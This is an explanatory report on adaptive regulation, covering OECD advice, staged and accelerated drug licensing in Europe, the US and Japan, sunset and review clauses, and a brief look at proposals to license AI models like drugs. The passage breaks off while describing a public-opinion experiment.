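# Adaptive regulation in practice: staged drug licensing, sunset clauses and regulatory sandboxes

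## What makes regulation adaptive, and what does the OECD recommend?

In adaptive regulation, a regulator grants a licence or writes a rule on partial evidence, plans from the start to collect more, and then uses it to decide whether to revise the licence or rule. Governments have tried versions of this when licensing medicines, passing temporary laws and supervising new financial products. In each case, the question is whether regulators learned from the evidence and acted on it.

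In most regulation, an agency studies a product or hazard, decides once and moves on. If the facts are uncertain, it can wait for better evidence, which may leave patients without a useful medicine, or it can act on a guess and keep the resulting decision for years. The timing is especially difficult with new technologies. *Regulating for the future*, a chapter of the *Regulatory Policy Outlook 2025* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, describes this as the Collingridge dilemma. People accept rules on a technology more easily while it is young and its effects are hard to know. By the time the evidence is better, resistance is stronger.

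Ecologists had faced a similar problem earlier. In the 1970s and 1980s, C. S. Holling and Carl Walters argued that managers should treat environmental policies as experiments to learn from, which they called adaptive management. A fishery manager who sets the same catch every year may never find out whether the stock could sustain a larger catch or is slowly declining, because the catch does not vary enough to show which is true. An adaptive manager writes down what competing models of the fish population predict, deliberately varies the catch across years or between similar stocks, compares the fish counts with the predictions, and resets the catch. The drawback is that the manager must set the catch for some stocks at a level they suspect is wrong.

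### The five elements

Outside ecology, the same loop needs five elements. Suppose a city council wants to let a company run delivery robots on its pavements, but nobody knows how often they will knock people over. The table shows a scheme the council might adopt and what would go wrong without each part.

| Element | In the city's scheme | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| An evidence plan fixed in advance | The company logs every collision; hospitals report pavement injuries in the trial districts and in two similar ones | The council gets whatever figures the company chose to keep |
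| A limited first decision | 50 robots in two districts | A mistake hurts people across the whole city, and no robot-free district remains for comparison |
| Data that could show failure | The council names, before launch, the injury rate it will not accept | Any result can pass for success |
| A date or trigger for deciding again | A vote in month 18, or within a week of a serious injury | The trial becomes permanent because nobody has to raise the matter |
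| The power to restrict, withdraw or widen | The council may ban the robots, limit their hours or open the whole city to them | The council learns that the robots are dangerous and cannot stop them |

The last element is hard to secure, even when a by-law provides for it. By month 18 the company has staff, customers and a lawyer, and the council may be unwilling to withdraw the permit even though it has the legal power to do so.

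Many rules change without anyone having planned to learn from them. For example, a legislature may amend a law within a year of a bridge collapse or a newspaper's exposure of a scandal. Such revisions are sometimes good, but they rely on whatever evidence the event happened to produce.

### A search for planned revision

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for cases of planned adaptation in US federal regulation, mainly of health, safety and the environment. They counted a policy only if the government had committed in advance to re-examine it afresh and someone was making a systematic effort to produce new facts for that re-examination.

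McCray and colleagues had some reason to expect a fair number of cases, because Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review their existing rules. Only Bush's 90-day review of 1992 left a public account of its results. McCray and colleagues started from a lawyers' summary of that review, then asked officials and administrative lawyers for more cases, and assembled 32 initiatives.

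The researchers excluded over half of the cases at once, either because they could not confirm that an agency had carried them out or because no rule had changed in substance. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some of the remaining agencies had changed rules without gathering new evidence on their effects, while others had gathered evidence but left their rules as they were. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, produced a series of studies on how its safety rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

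Of the five programmes that remained, the most developed was the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) review of air quality standards. In 1977 Congress required a fresh scientific review of each standard every five years. EPA research staff summarise the evidence on a pollutant, an outside committee checks the summary, and only then do policy officials consider a new limit. For particulate matter, the fine soot and dust in air, Congress also funded ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. As studies tied the harm to smaller particles, the EPA moved from measuring all suspended particles to those under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5. The EPA learned from the evidence and acted on it, but often late. It missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued. McCray and colleagues leave open whether the standard would have changed as fast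 without the mandatory reviews.

Aviation safety reviews follow accidents rather than a timetable. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the agency that certifies aircraft, investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes. Across all forms of transport, it had issued well over 10,000 recommendations, and the responsible authorities had carried out more than 80% of them. The other three programmes were weaker. The Food and Drug Administration relied on busy doctors to report side effects of drugs already on sale. The researchers also describe a stronger version, a full review of each new drug after five years on the market, but at that point it was only a proposal from the Institute of Medicine. Two programmes for updating nutrition standards, one for people and one for animals, had gone from regular to occasional reviews as federal funding shrank.

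So five out of 32 is, if anything, a generous count. The two-part test is also looser than the five elements, because an air quality standard can pass it despite covering the whole country from the start, with no limited first decision. However, the search was informal, and McCray and colleagues expected that more searching might turn up more cases.

The researchers offer plausible conjectures for the scarcity. Agencies find it hard to enforce a rule that may soon be relaxed, and reversing a rule makes them look weak. Some officials also said that their budgets barely covered writing new rules, let alone reviewing old ones. The researchers were more puzzled that outside groups, which spend heavily on fighting new rules, seldom press to reopen them later. Perhaps firms prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that changes, and perhaps campaigners fear that richer opponents would win repeated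 contests. In the three most prominent cases, the push came from outside the agency.

Two of their observations bear on how to design such a scheme. First, all five programmes separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided on the rule. Second, no agency or funder wants to pay for research on a decision that everyone takes to be permanent. Setting a date for the next decision gives them a reason to fund the research.

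### The forms it takes

Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-wrote the 2012 paper that set out adaptive licensing for medicines, with Hans-Georg Eichler as lead author. Under this approach, which regulators later called adaptive pathways, a regulator approves a medicine early for a limited group of patients and revises the licence as planned evidence arrives. In a conference talk, *Lessons of the Past*, Oye (2016) split the scheme into a front end and a back end. The front end is an earlier, conditional approval, limited to patients for whom the balance of benefit and risk justifies it. In the back end, analysts study safety and effectiveness using data on these patients from registries and electronic health records, and the regulator adapts the label and the licence.

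A legislature can give a law a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to evaluate the law by a set date but leaves it in force whatever the evaluation finds. Experimental legislation applies a temporary rule or exemption to part of a territory or population, so that the government can test a policy before deciding whether to adopt it generally. A regulatory sandbox, such as the UK Financial Conduct Authority's, lets firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed.

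None of these supplies all five elements by itself. A sunset clause sets a date and makes withdrawal the default, but a legislature can renew the law without having learned anything. A review clause requires an evaluation but doesn't require anyone to act on it. A sandbox limits the first decision, but the regulator may not draw any conclusions from it for its own rules.

### The OECD's advice

The most prominent international text on adaptive regulation is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation*, which ministers adopted on 6 October 2021. OECD Recommendations are not legally binding. Governments that adhere to one make a political commitment to try to implement it, and the OECD cannot penalise them if they do not.

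The advice has four pillars:

- adjusting the tools of rule-making, such as impact assessment, consultation and ex post evaluation (the assessment of a rule's effects after it has come into force);
- co-operation between regulators, within a country and across borders;
- governance frameworks that look ahead and leave room for experiments;
- enforcement that follows risk and data.

The OECD's *Practical Guidance on Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* urges governments to replace "regulate and forget" with "adapt and learn". It advises them to track the effects of rules continuously, write review requirements into the rules, and decide when proposing a rule what data a later evaluation will need and who is responsible for it. Analysis may have to become more frequent and sometimes less thorough.

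The OECD favours sandboxes and similar trials. It says an exemption from the rules should fill a well-defined gap, run for a limited time, and come with a written rationale, fair criteria for choosing firms, and safeguards for citizens and the environment. An independent body could oversee the exemptions, to reduce the risk that the regulator ends up serving the firms it supervises. On enforcement, the OECD advises regulators to concentrate on the greatest risks, take account of a firm's compliance record, use real-time data where possible, co-operate with foreign authorities, and help innovators understand which rules apply to them.

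Much of this matches the five elements. It is weakest on failure, because the OECD suggests performance indicators but does not ask governments to state beforehand which result would end an exemption. Most of the items are also things governments "could" consider, so a government can adhere to the Recommendation with little risk of breaching it. The OECD does concede that flexible rules give officials more discretion and take away some predictability and legal protection, which enthusiasts tend to leave out.

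A 2024 OECD paper on regulatory experimentation, which the OECD's 2025 chapter draws on, gives more detail on what a sound trial needs. Organisers should plan how they will collect and analyse data and what they will do with the results. They also need to interpret the results correctly and have a mechanism for using them in the next decision. Italy has an unusually firm mechanism in its cross-sector sandbox, Sperimentazione Italia. A government department evaluates each trial and gives ministers an opinion on possible rule changes, and the government has committed itself to starting the necessary changes within 90 days.

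Such trials can lead to new rules. Canada's transport ministry issued special licences for drone flights that the rules did not yet allow, and used the evidence to amend its aviation regulations. Singapore ran a telemedicine sandbox from 2018 to 2021 and moved to a licensing scheme in 2023. But the OECD picked these cases because they had produced tangible results, so they are weak evidence of how often sandboxes change rules. Trials also take time and money, and firms inside them may gain an advantage over competitors outside.

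### How many governments do it

The OECD has tracked ex post evaluation longer than any other part of its advice, and governments are not good at it. According to an OECD breakdown of its 2024 survey, 7 of 38 member countries require periodic evaluation of all primary laws and another 4 require it for major ones. Thirteen require it only for some laws, and 14 have no requirement. The average score for the quality of evaluation systems for primary laws rose from 0.89 in 2014 to 1.34 in 2024, on a scale from 0 to 4. Formal requirements improved least, while the number of countries with written guidance on how to evaluate rose from 10 to 26 over the same decade.

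*Way forward*, a chapter of the OECD's 2026 report *Smart Regulations, Strong Business*, says that 31% of countries require periodic evaluation of all or major regulations. The earlier breakdown gives 11 of 38 countries, or 29%; the share would be 31% if the European Union were counted as a thirty-ninth respondent with such a requirement. Some governments use cost thresholds to decide what to review. Germany requires an evaluation if a proposal creates more than €1 million in annual compliance costs. The Slovak Republic's threshold is €10,000 in total expected costs for businesses, and it can also trigger a review when the original estimates look wrong.

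The number of countries that carry out the evaluations is less clear. The closest figure in the OECD chapter is that just under half of members report an evaluation that led to a tangible improvement, even though a single example is enough to count.

The newer parts of the agenda have not spread far either. About a third of members told the OECD that they had adapted their impact assessments to deal with innovation, and fewer had done the same for ex post evaluation. The OECD examined 14 regulatory proposals on artificial intelligence and found that their drafters widely recognised the importance of evaluating the rules later. It left for future study whether anyone will do so and to what effect.

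All these figures describe requirements and practices, not whether the Recommendation has led to safer products, better rules or more useful innovation. The OECD's *Strengthening regulatory quality for people, the planet and prosperity* (2025) concedes that governments often adopt good practices in a "box-checking approach" with too little attention to outcomes. The OECD's five-year report to its Council, due by October 2026, must cover the Recommendation's implementation, dissemination and continued relevance, but the mandate does not mention effects on outcomes.

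Even as a measure of adoption, the survey matches the 2021 Recommendation only loosely. The OECD (2025) explains in its guide to the data that the scores are based on an older Recommendation, from 2012. The questions on agile governance do not count towards the scores, and they are new in the 2024 round, so there are no earlier answers to compare them with.

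## Did staged drug licensing deliver the evidence it promised?

Early drug licensing is a stricter test of adaptive regulation than the OECD's surveys. When a regulator licenses a drug early, the company must submit specific studies afterwards, and anyone can check whether it submitted them and what the regulator did with them.

### The proposal

In *Adaptive licensing* (2012), Eichler and colleagues objected to the single yes-or-no decision at the centre of drug regulation. On the day it is licensed, an experimental therapy officially becomes a fully vetted, safe and effective one, although doctors will keep learning about it for years. Hardly any patients can get the drug before then, but afterwards doctors can prescribe it to almost anyone, and often nobody records what happens to them.

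Eichler was senior medical officer at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU. Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015), in *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*, developed the alternative with co-authors from regulators, drug companies, insurers and patient groups. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The company, regulators and payers (the insurers and health services that buy medicines) agree early on which studies the company will run and by when.
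2. The regulator licenses the drug for a defined group of patients, often on the basis of small trials.
3. The company runs further trials. Regulators and payers try to keep prescribing within the licensed group, and researchers follow patients through registries and health records.
4. The regulator reviews the results and widens the licence, restricts it or withdraws it. Payers adjust what they cover, and the cycle repeats.

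One example is ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug that acts on a protein with more than 1,900 known mutations. Some mutations are common enough for a randomised trial, while others are so rare that only case series are possible. European regulators therefore agreed a plan that used different types of study for different groups.

Eichler and colleagues argue that staged licensing changes how much uncertainty a regulator accepts about a drug's benefits and risks, not the trade-off between them. At each stage, the expected benefits must still outweigh the expected risks for the patients covered. If a drug seriously harms an estimated 2% of patients, the expected risk is the same whether the true figure probably lies between 1% and 3% or could be anywhere from almost nothing to 10%, but the second estimate is much less certain. A conventional regulator waits for clear and convincing evidence,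 while an adaptive one may act on the balance of probabilities, provided that it tells patients it is doing so and keeps monitoring.

They also claim that patients would bear less *realised* risk than they do now. A drug's inherent risk is the chance that it harms a patient in a given setting, and its realised risk is the number of patients it actually harms. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors connected thalidomide with malformed limbs in babies only after around 10,000 cases. In 2005, they connected natalizumab with a rare brain disease after three. The argument is that if regulators start with a small, closely monitored group, they can catch a problem before it harms many people.

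This is a prediction, and the examples favour it because both harms were rare and easy to notice. Eichler and colleagues concede that regulators still struggle to detect a small increase in a common event, such as heart attacks among people with diabetes, or to measure how well a drug works in ordinary care. An ineffective drug is hard to detect because it produces no alarming cases.

The limits of early licensing are also unclear. Eichler and colleagues argue that slow diseases can be as urgent as fast ones, because each year of delay leaves more patients past the point at which treatment could help. Ermisch, Bucsics and colleagues (2016) worried in *Payers' Views of the Changes Arising through the Possible Adoption of Adaptive Pathways* that this reasoning could justify early licences for every new medicine.

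### The European pilot

The EMA tried out the approach, by then called adaptive pathways, between 2014 and 2016. Companies brought in drugs already under development, and the agency discussed with them how to stage the evidence under existing rules, without creating a new type of licence. According to its closing announcement, *Adaptive pathways*, the EMA received 62 applications and chose 18 for in-depth meetings. Seven reached formal advice, six of them jointly with the national bodies that assess whether a medicine is worth paying for.

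The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) lists fairly basic reasons why the EMA turned most applicants away. Some plans left no room to expand the licence in steps, some addressed no unmet need, and some drugs were too far along in development for the company to change its plan. A few accepted proposals stalled because advice on the detailed protocols raised doubts about whether the studies were feasible or sound.

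The agency kept the discussions confidential because, it said, they involved commercially sensitive information. Its final report did not identify the products or describe the proposed trials in detail, although at least four companies announced that they were taking part, as Brennan (2016) reported in *EMA to Continue Adaptive Pathways Program as Pilot Ends*. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the agency's general comments. Prescrire's *EMA's report on adaptive pathways* (2016) quotes the agency's finding that most plans were "vague in terms of the purpose" of collecting data outside randomised trials. The submissions also lacked a critical discussion of bias in those data.

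The EMA presented its pilot as proof that regulators, national assessment bodies, healthcare professionals and patients could agree on a plan. The pilot may have shown that, but it could not test the full cycle of staged licensing. No pilot drug had a licence when the project ended, so nobody had run a follow-up study, widened a licence or withdrawn one.

### The critics and the replies

Davis, Lexchin and three colleagues argued in *"Adaptive pathways" to drug authorisation* (2016) that the case for the scheme rested on assumptions that experience had already undermined. Four of the five had signed an earlier letter of protest to the EMA. Eichler and Guido Rasi, the agency's executive director, had answered that letter in June 2016 in a reply also titled *Adaptive pathways*, so the two sides had already debated much of this.

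Davis and colleagues expected the promised studies to come late. They cited evidence that confirmatory studies for drugs with conditional EU licences took a median of four years to complete, and that half finished only after substantial delays. In one case, the EMA approved bedaquiline for drug-resistant tuberculosis in 2014 even though trial data pointed to a fivefold increase in the risk of death. The company did not have to report its study of long-term mortality until 2022. Rasi and Eichler rejected the charge that companies ignored their commitments, citing an EMA-led study from 2011 that found compliance generally very good. They added that a 2012 law had strengthened monitoring. In September 2016, Eichler (2016) described compliance as "generally good (but start of studies slow)" in slides for a talk on *Adaptive Pathways*. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a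 company can eventually meet its commitment while patients wait years for the results.

Observational data, such as registries and health records, show what happened to people who took a drug, but those people may differ from the ones who did not. Davis and colleagues pointed to hormone replacement therapy, which seemed in observational studies to protect against heart attacks and dementia until randomised trials overturned both findings. More than a dozen observational studies had failed to settle whether the diabetes drug pioglitazone causes bladder cancer. Rasi and Eichler replied that randomised trials can mislead too, and that observational data would complement trials where they left gaps. EMA's *Adaptive Pathways Workshop* describes one precedent, in which the agency used registry data in 2015 to widen the licence of eculizumab, a drug for a rare blood disease for which a trial with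 an untreated group was not appropriate. Still, the vague plans in the pilot suggest that most companies had not worked out when such data would be good enough.

The proponents conceded the most on withdrawing drugs. Davis and colleagues doubted that regulators could restrict a drug once companies had promoted it as a breakthrough, and noted that doctors are slow to abandon treatments that trials have discredited. Rasi and Eichler acknowledged disappointing experiences but said that restrictions could work with planning. The critics observed that this claim rested on two relatively small surveys. Eichler and colleagues had written in 2015 that removing a drug could be politically difficult, and at the EMA's workshop in December 2016 Eichler said that an exit strategy was still needed.

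An invented example shows why it matters so much how quickly regulators withdraw drugs that fail. Suppose 1,000 patients a year would take each new drug, half of these drugs fail, and early licensing brings access four years sooner. The failure rate is realistic, since Davis and colleagues report that nearly half of drugs that succeed in mid-stage trials fail in the large final ones. For each drug licensed early, an expected 2,000 patients (0.5 × 4 × 1,000) gain early access to a working drug. If the regulator takes five years to withdraw a failing drug, an expected 2,500 patients (0.5 × 5 × 1,000) are exposed to one. If it takes nine years, the number is 4,500.

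Each further year of delay adds 500 people to the second group and none to the first. But these head counts don't measure how much patients benefit from a drug that works. A drug that adds ten years of life could justify exposing many patients to ineffective drugs, but one that adds three weeks probably could not.

### The American record

The closest large body of evidence comes from accelerated approval, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used since 1992. The FDA approves a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure like tumour shrinkage that stands in for what matters to patients, such as survival. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit. If they do, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one; otherwise, it can withdraw the approval.

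Adaptive licensing would start with a narrow group of patients, revise the licence repeatedly and involve payers in the planning, whereas accelerated approval depends mainly on one promised confirmatory study. American doctors may also prescribe a drug outside its approved use, so a narrow licence limits them less. The US record is therefore a better guide to follow-up and withdrawal than to starting with a narrow group.

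Ian Liu and colleagues (2024) followed the 46 cancer indications (a drug paired with a specific use) that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, while 10 were off the market and 7 were still pending (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, 2024). Only 20 had shown clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life (The Hospitalist), so the FDA had converted nine without such evidence.

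Much of that gap comes from what the FDA accepted as confirmation. Liu and colleagues also examined all 48 conversions among approvals from 2013 to 2023, and AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) gives the results. The FDA based 40% of the conversions on longer survival, 44% on the time before the cancer grew, which is itself often only a surrogate, and most of the rest on tumour response. It converted one drug's approval despite a negative trial. A drug with no demonstrated survival benefit may still be useful, since a longer or larger trial might find one. But Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, pointed out that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval.

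In December 2022, Congress tried to speed up confirmatory trials by allowing the FDA to require that a trial be under way before approval or start within a set time afterwards. It also gave the agency a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval, as HealthDay (2024) reported.

Two studies from 2025 support the first change. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that conversion to full approval took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it was not. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) found medians of 3.8 and 7.3 years for withdrawn drugs, but this comparison is rough because there were only 31 withdrawals. Part of the difference may be a selection effect, because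 companies with promising drugs may start their trials sooner. Drugs that extended survival also converted faster, in 2.2 years against 3.7 for the others, so a drug that has waited a long time for confirmation is less likely to extend survival than a newly approved one.

The FDA now acts more often than it used to when the evidence for a drug is unfavorable or missing. Of the 31 withdrawals in three decades, 24 came in the five years before August 2024. Of the 31 drugs withdrawn, twelve had shown no benefit, ten raised concerns about safety or efficacy, and nine lacked confirmatory data.

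Early access to new cancer drugs appears to have helped many US patients, but the benefits were very uneven and came mostly from a few drugs. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs during the early-access period for approvals from 2012 to 2020. About 17% took a drug for a use that later lost its approval, and 45% took one that extended survival. The researchers modelled a total gain of about 76,000 years of life, 68% of it from three approvals. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

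More recent news does not suggest that the delays are over. The FDA granted Zepzelca accelerated approval for previously treated small cell lung cancer in June 2020, before the reform. It withdrew that approval on 30 September 2026 because the confirmatory trial had failed to show longer survival, as Attobrah (2026) reported in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*. The same month, Hilzenrath (2026) found in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many of the studies companies owe the FDA after approval were behind schedule or overdue. That count also includes studies of medical devices and ordinary safety studies, so it does not measure accelerated approval alone.

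### Licences that expire: Europe and Japan

The EU's conditional marketing authorisation resembles accelerated approval, but the licence lasts only one year. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* explains that the EMA renews it annually until the company has supplied the missing data. According to *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation*, to qualify, a company must show that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, that the drug addresses an unmet need, that the company will probably be able to supply the data, and that the benefit of immediate access exceeds the risk of licensing the drug before those data are in.

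This is meant to supply a date for deciding again, one of the five elements of adaptive regulation, but the plan has often been an afterthought. At the EMA's 2016 workshop Tomas Salmonson, who chaired its medicines committee, said that many companies asked for a conditional licence only once it was clear that they would not get a standard one. The annual renewal has not forced quick answers either. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* reports that by March 2025 fewer than half of the cancer medicines conditionally licensed in those years had moved to a standard licence or left the market. Some of the rest had been on sale for little more than two years, so not all of them were late.

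Japan went further in 2014 for regenerative medicines, such as cell and gene therapies. A company can get a licence by showing that its product is safe and probably works, but the licence lapses after at most seven years unless the company then proves that the product works, much as a sunset clause ends a statute. In 2015, after a trial in seven patients, the health ministry approved HeartSheet, a patch of the patient's own muscle cells for severe heart failure. It later extended HeartSheet's five-year term to eight years. In July 2024 a ministry panel concluded that the follow-up data had not shown that HeartSheet worked, and the product came off the market. The ministry also approved Collategene, a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by poor circulation, in 2019. Its maker, AnGes, withdrew its application for full approval in June 2024 because the follow-up had not reproduced the earlier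 results.

Japan's expiry dates led to the removal of products that had not been shown to work, which critics of adaptive pathways had doubted regulators could achieve. But removing HeartSheet took almost nine years, about as long as the longer delay in the invented example. The ministry has kept using the scheme. It approved Akuugo, a cell therapy for brain injury, in July 2024 and Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2025. In early 2026 it added two products grown from reprogrammed stem cells, one for Parkinson's disease and one, ReHeart, for heart failure. ReHeart's main trial had eight patients, one more than HeartSheet's.

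### Licensing AI models like drugs

Several researchers and executives have proposed that governments license the most advanced AI models as the FDA licenses drugs. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examines approval regulation, in which a developer must run required experiments before it can get a licence. They think a simple copy of the drug system would fit AI badly. Developers keep modifying their models and other firms build on them, so the product is hard to define. Nobody can yet list the possible harms well enough to design trials around them, and some harms could spread well beyond the people who use the model. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out licensing, but they want regulators to learn from lighter rules and better tests first. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute,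 a US policy research group, is more favourable. It argues that the FDA's control over market entry makes companies produce information they would otherwise not collect. The drug record supports that for evidence gathered before approval, while the company still needs the regulator's permission to sell. The record is much weaker for evidence promised for later. Withdrawal could also be even harder for AI than for drugs, because anyone who has downloaded a model's published weights can keep running it.

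## Do sunset and review clauses make legislators learn?

Japan's early licences for regenerative medicines lapse unless the company proves that its product works. A law with a sunset clause also has an expiry date, but the legislature can usually renew it without proof that it works. Whether legislators learn therefore depends on what they do before the law expires.

### Three defaults

If nobody acts, a law with a sunset clause expires, while a law with a review clause stays in force. An experiment ends unless the legislature extends the tested rule to everyone. Australia applies sunset clauses broadly, so its regulations expire after ten years unless the government exempts them or defers the date (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022, *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*). Review clauses are common in Canadian statutes.

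Sunset clauses and experiments also have different purposes. Flückiger (2024), in *Tracing the Evolutionary Path of Experimental Law*, notes that sunset laws were meant to slow the growth of state regulation. Strict experimental legislation tests a rule under a protocol set beforehand, normally by comparing the people it covers with a control group. A sunset law can therefore expire on time without producing any evidence about whether it worked.

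A conditional sunset clause tries to combine sunset and review by making a law lapse unless an evaluation finds that it works. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) distinguishes two versions. In one, the legislature must still vote to renew the law after a favourable evaluation. In the other, a favourable evaluation keeps the law in force automatically, so legislators who want to end it must repeal it. Neither version is widely used.

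### The argument from information

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, such as terrorism after 11 September 2001. Legislators know least about such a risk when they first act on it. A temporary law lets them act at once and sets a date to decide again with more and better information. It also spreads the effort of deciding over time, which makes it easier to try a policy and adjust it.

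Legislators can amend or repeal a permanent law too, but repeal is harder than letting a law lapse. In the United States, both chambers of Congress and the president must normally agree to repeal a law. Elbridge Gerry argued in the First Congress that without an expiry date, the president or a single chamber could block the repeal of a tax. With an expiry date, a single chamber can end the law by refusing to renew it. The law's supporters must therefore win votes to keep it, but they don't have to present evidence.

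Gersen traces part of the argument to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund the army for only two years at a time. Hamilton expected each renewal to force legislators to reconsider whether the country needed an army and to give the opposition a chance to alert the public. Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously right. Legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one and then examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal.

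Kysar (2011) denied that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In work that Underhill and Ayres discuss, Kysar also argues that legislators can use an approaching expiry date to extract concessions from interest groups that want to keep a law. For example, a tax credit that expires every two years gives its beneficiaries a regular reason to lobby, whether or not anyone has studied the credit.

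Lawyers also raise objections about legal certainty and equal treatment, which apply most strongly to experiments. Legal certainty requires that people can find out which rules apply to them and plan accordingly, and the Dutch Council of State has repeatedly worried that experimental laws undermine it. Equal treatment is a problem because an experiment deliberately applies different rules to similar people.

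Sofia Ranchordás, a professor of public law, answers both objections in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021). An experiment can satisfy legal certainty without foreseeing everything, if people know who is running it, how long it will last, how it will end and what their legal position is in the meantime. An earlier article, *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), argued that some temporary uncertainty may be needed to keep laws in step with society, which makes them more certain in the long run. On equality, Ranchordás replies that every experiment has to treat people differently, and that this is lawful if the terms are clear and the difference is necessary and proportionate to the expected benefits. Courts have accepted similar reasoning. Flückiger reports that in 1982 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court allowed the government to try out a 50 km/h limit in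 some towns.

The unequal treatment in an experiment is justified only if the experiment is designed well enough to produce evidence. Some harms also outlast the law that caused them. In an interview for Kotler Hadari's *The political turmoil* (2020), the Israeli legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov gives the example of a two-month law under which thieves lose a hand.

### Sunset review in the American states

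The largest attempt to make legislators reconsider their decisions on a timetable began in Colorado in 1976. The campaign group Common Cause had proposed that government agencies should close on a fixed date unless the legislature reviewed them and voted to keep them. The reviews were supposed to eliminate unnecessary agencies and improve the rest.

Underhill and Ayres cite one survey that found that 36 states had adopted sunset review between 1976 and 1982, and another, from 1990, that found that 12 states had discontinued it. The reviews took a lot of time and money, interest groups lobbied hard to protect the agencies they dealt with, few citizens took part, and the expected closures did not happen. Many of the states that still hold reviews limit them to licensing boards or to agencies the legislature selects.

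Texas, which adopted its law in 1977, built a permanent body to do the work. The Sunset Advisory Commission has ten legislators and two members of the public, with its own professional staff. Most agencies come up for review about every 12 years, in the following steps:

1. The agency submits an evaluation of itself.
2. The commission's staff examine the agency and publish their recommendations.
3. The commission hears public testimony and votes on what to propose.
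4. The legislature passes a bill to continue the agency, usually with changes, or the agency closes after a period for winding up its affairs.

By the early 2020s, the Texas legislature had abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred about 50 more. It had also enacted roughly four-fifths of the commission's recommendations since 2001. The share of recommendations enacted is the better sign of learning, because most reviews change how an agency works rather than close it. These figures don't show whether the changes improved public services, or how many the legislature would have made without the reviews.

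The threat of closure can also interfere with the review. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without passing the bill needed to keep five agencies open, including the board that licenses doctors. Few people wanted the state to stop licensing doctors, so the bill had become a bargaining chip in a fight over unrelated measures. The governor called a special session, and legislators extended the agencies' lives.

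### Temporary laws in Israel

Sunset review in the states concerns agencies. One of the few extensive empirical studies of sunset clauses in ordinary statutes examined how the Knesset, Israel's parliament, had used temporary laws since its foundation. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) summarises it in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*. Temporary laws rose from 3.49% of the laws passed by the 1st Knesset to 15.41% of those passed by the 19th, which sat from 2013 to 2015.

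Most of the temporary laws had expired, which contradicts the common belief that temporary laws nearly always become permanent. Bar-Siman-Tov suggests that temporary laws may be a useful way to end policies. However, many may have been extended before they expired, and their expiry does not show that legislators acted on evidence. Bar-Siman-Tov concluded that the findings challenge the supposed link between temporary legislation and better, more experimental regulation.

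Later research by Bar-Siman-Tov and two colleagues helps explain why. They found legislators who said they would support a law only if it was temporary. Ministries that could not agree used temporary laws as a compromise, and some legislators hoped that a time limit would help a law survive in the High Court. Once a temporary law had passed, its existence became a reason to renew it.

According to Kotler Hadari, the researchers found 68 temporary laws whose wording left it unclear how long they would last. A law that let security guards take their work guns home had been extended for five years, and the campaigners who challenged it in court said that nobody had collected data on its effects. When data did exist, legislators sometimes received them only on the morning of the debate. The researchers therefore want every temporary law to specify the data that officials must collect and to require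 a report to the Knesset before any renewal.

### What the public makes of an expiry date

Temporary bills seem to pass more easily. Underhill and Ayres cite a study of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007–2009, in which 13% of bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of permanent ones. But sponsors may add time limits to bills that were already likely to pass, so the comparison does not show that time limits persuade legislators.

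To isolate the effect, Underhill and Ayres ran a randomised experiment in 2019 with 1,639 US adults recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read about one proposed law, either on drug overdoses or on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The law was liberal, neutral or conservative. For example, the liberal overdose law legalised supervised places to inject drugs, while the conservative one increased penalties for possession.

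The researchers also varied the law's expiry terms. One version had no expiry date, another expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, and a third expired after five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked.

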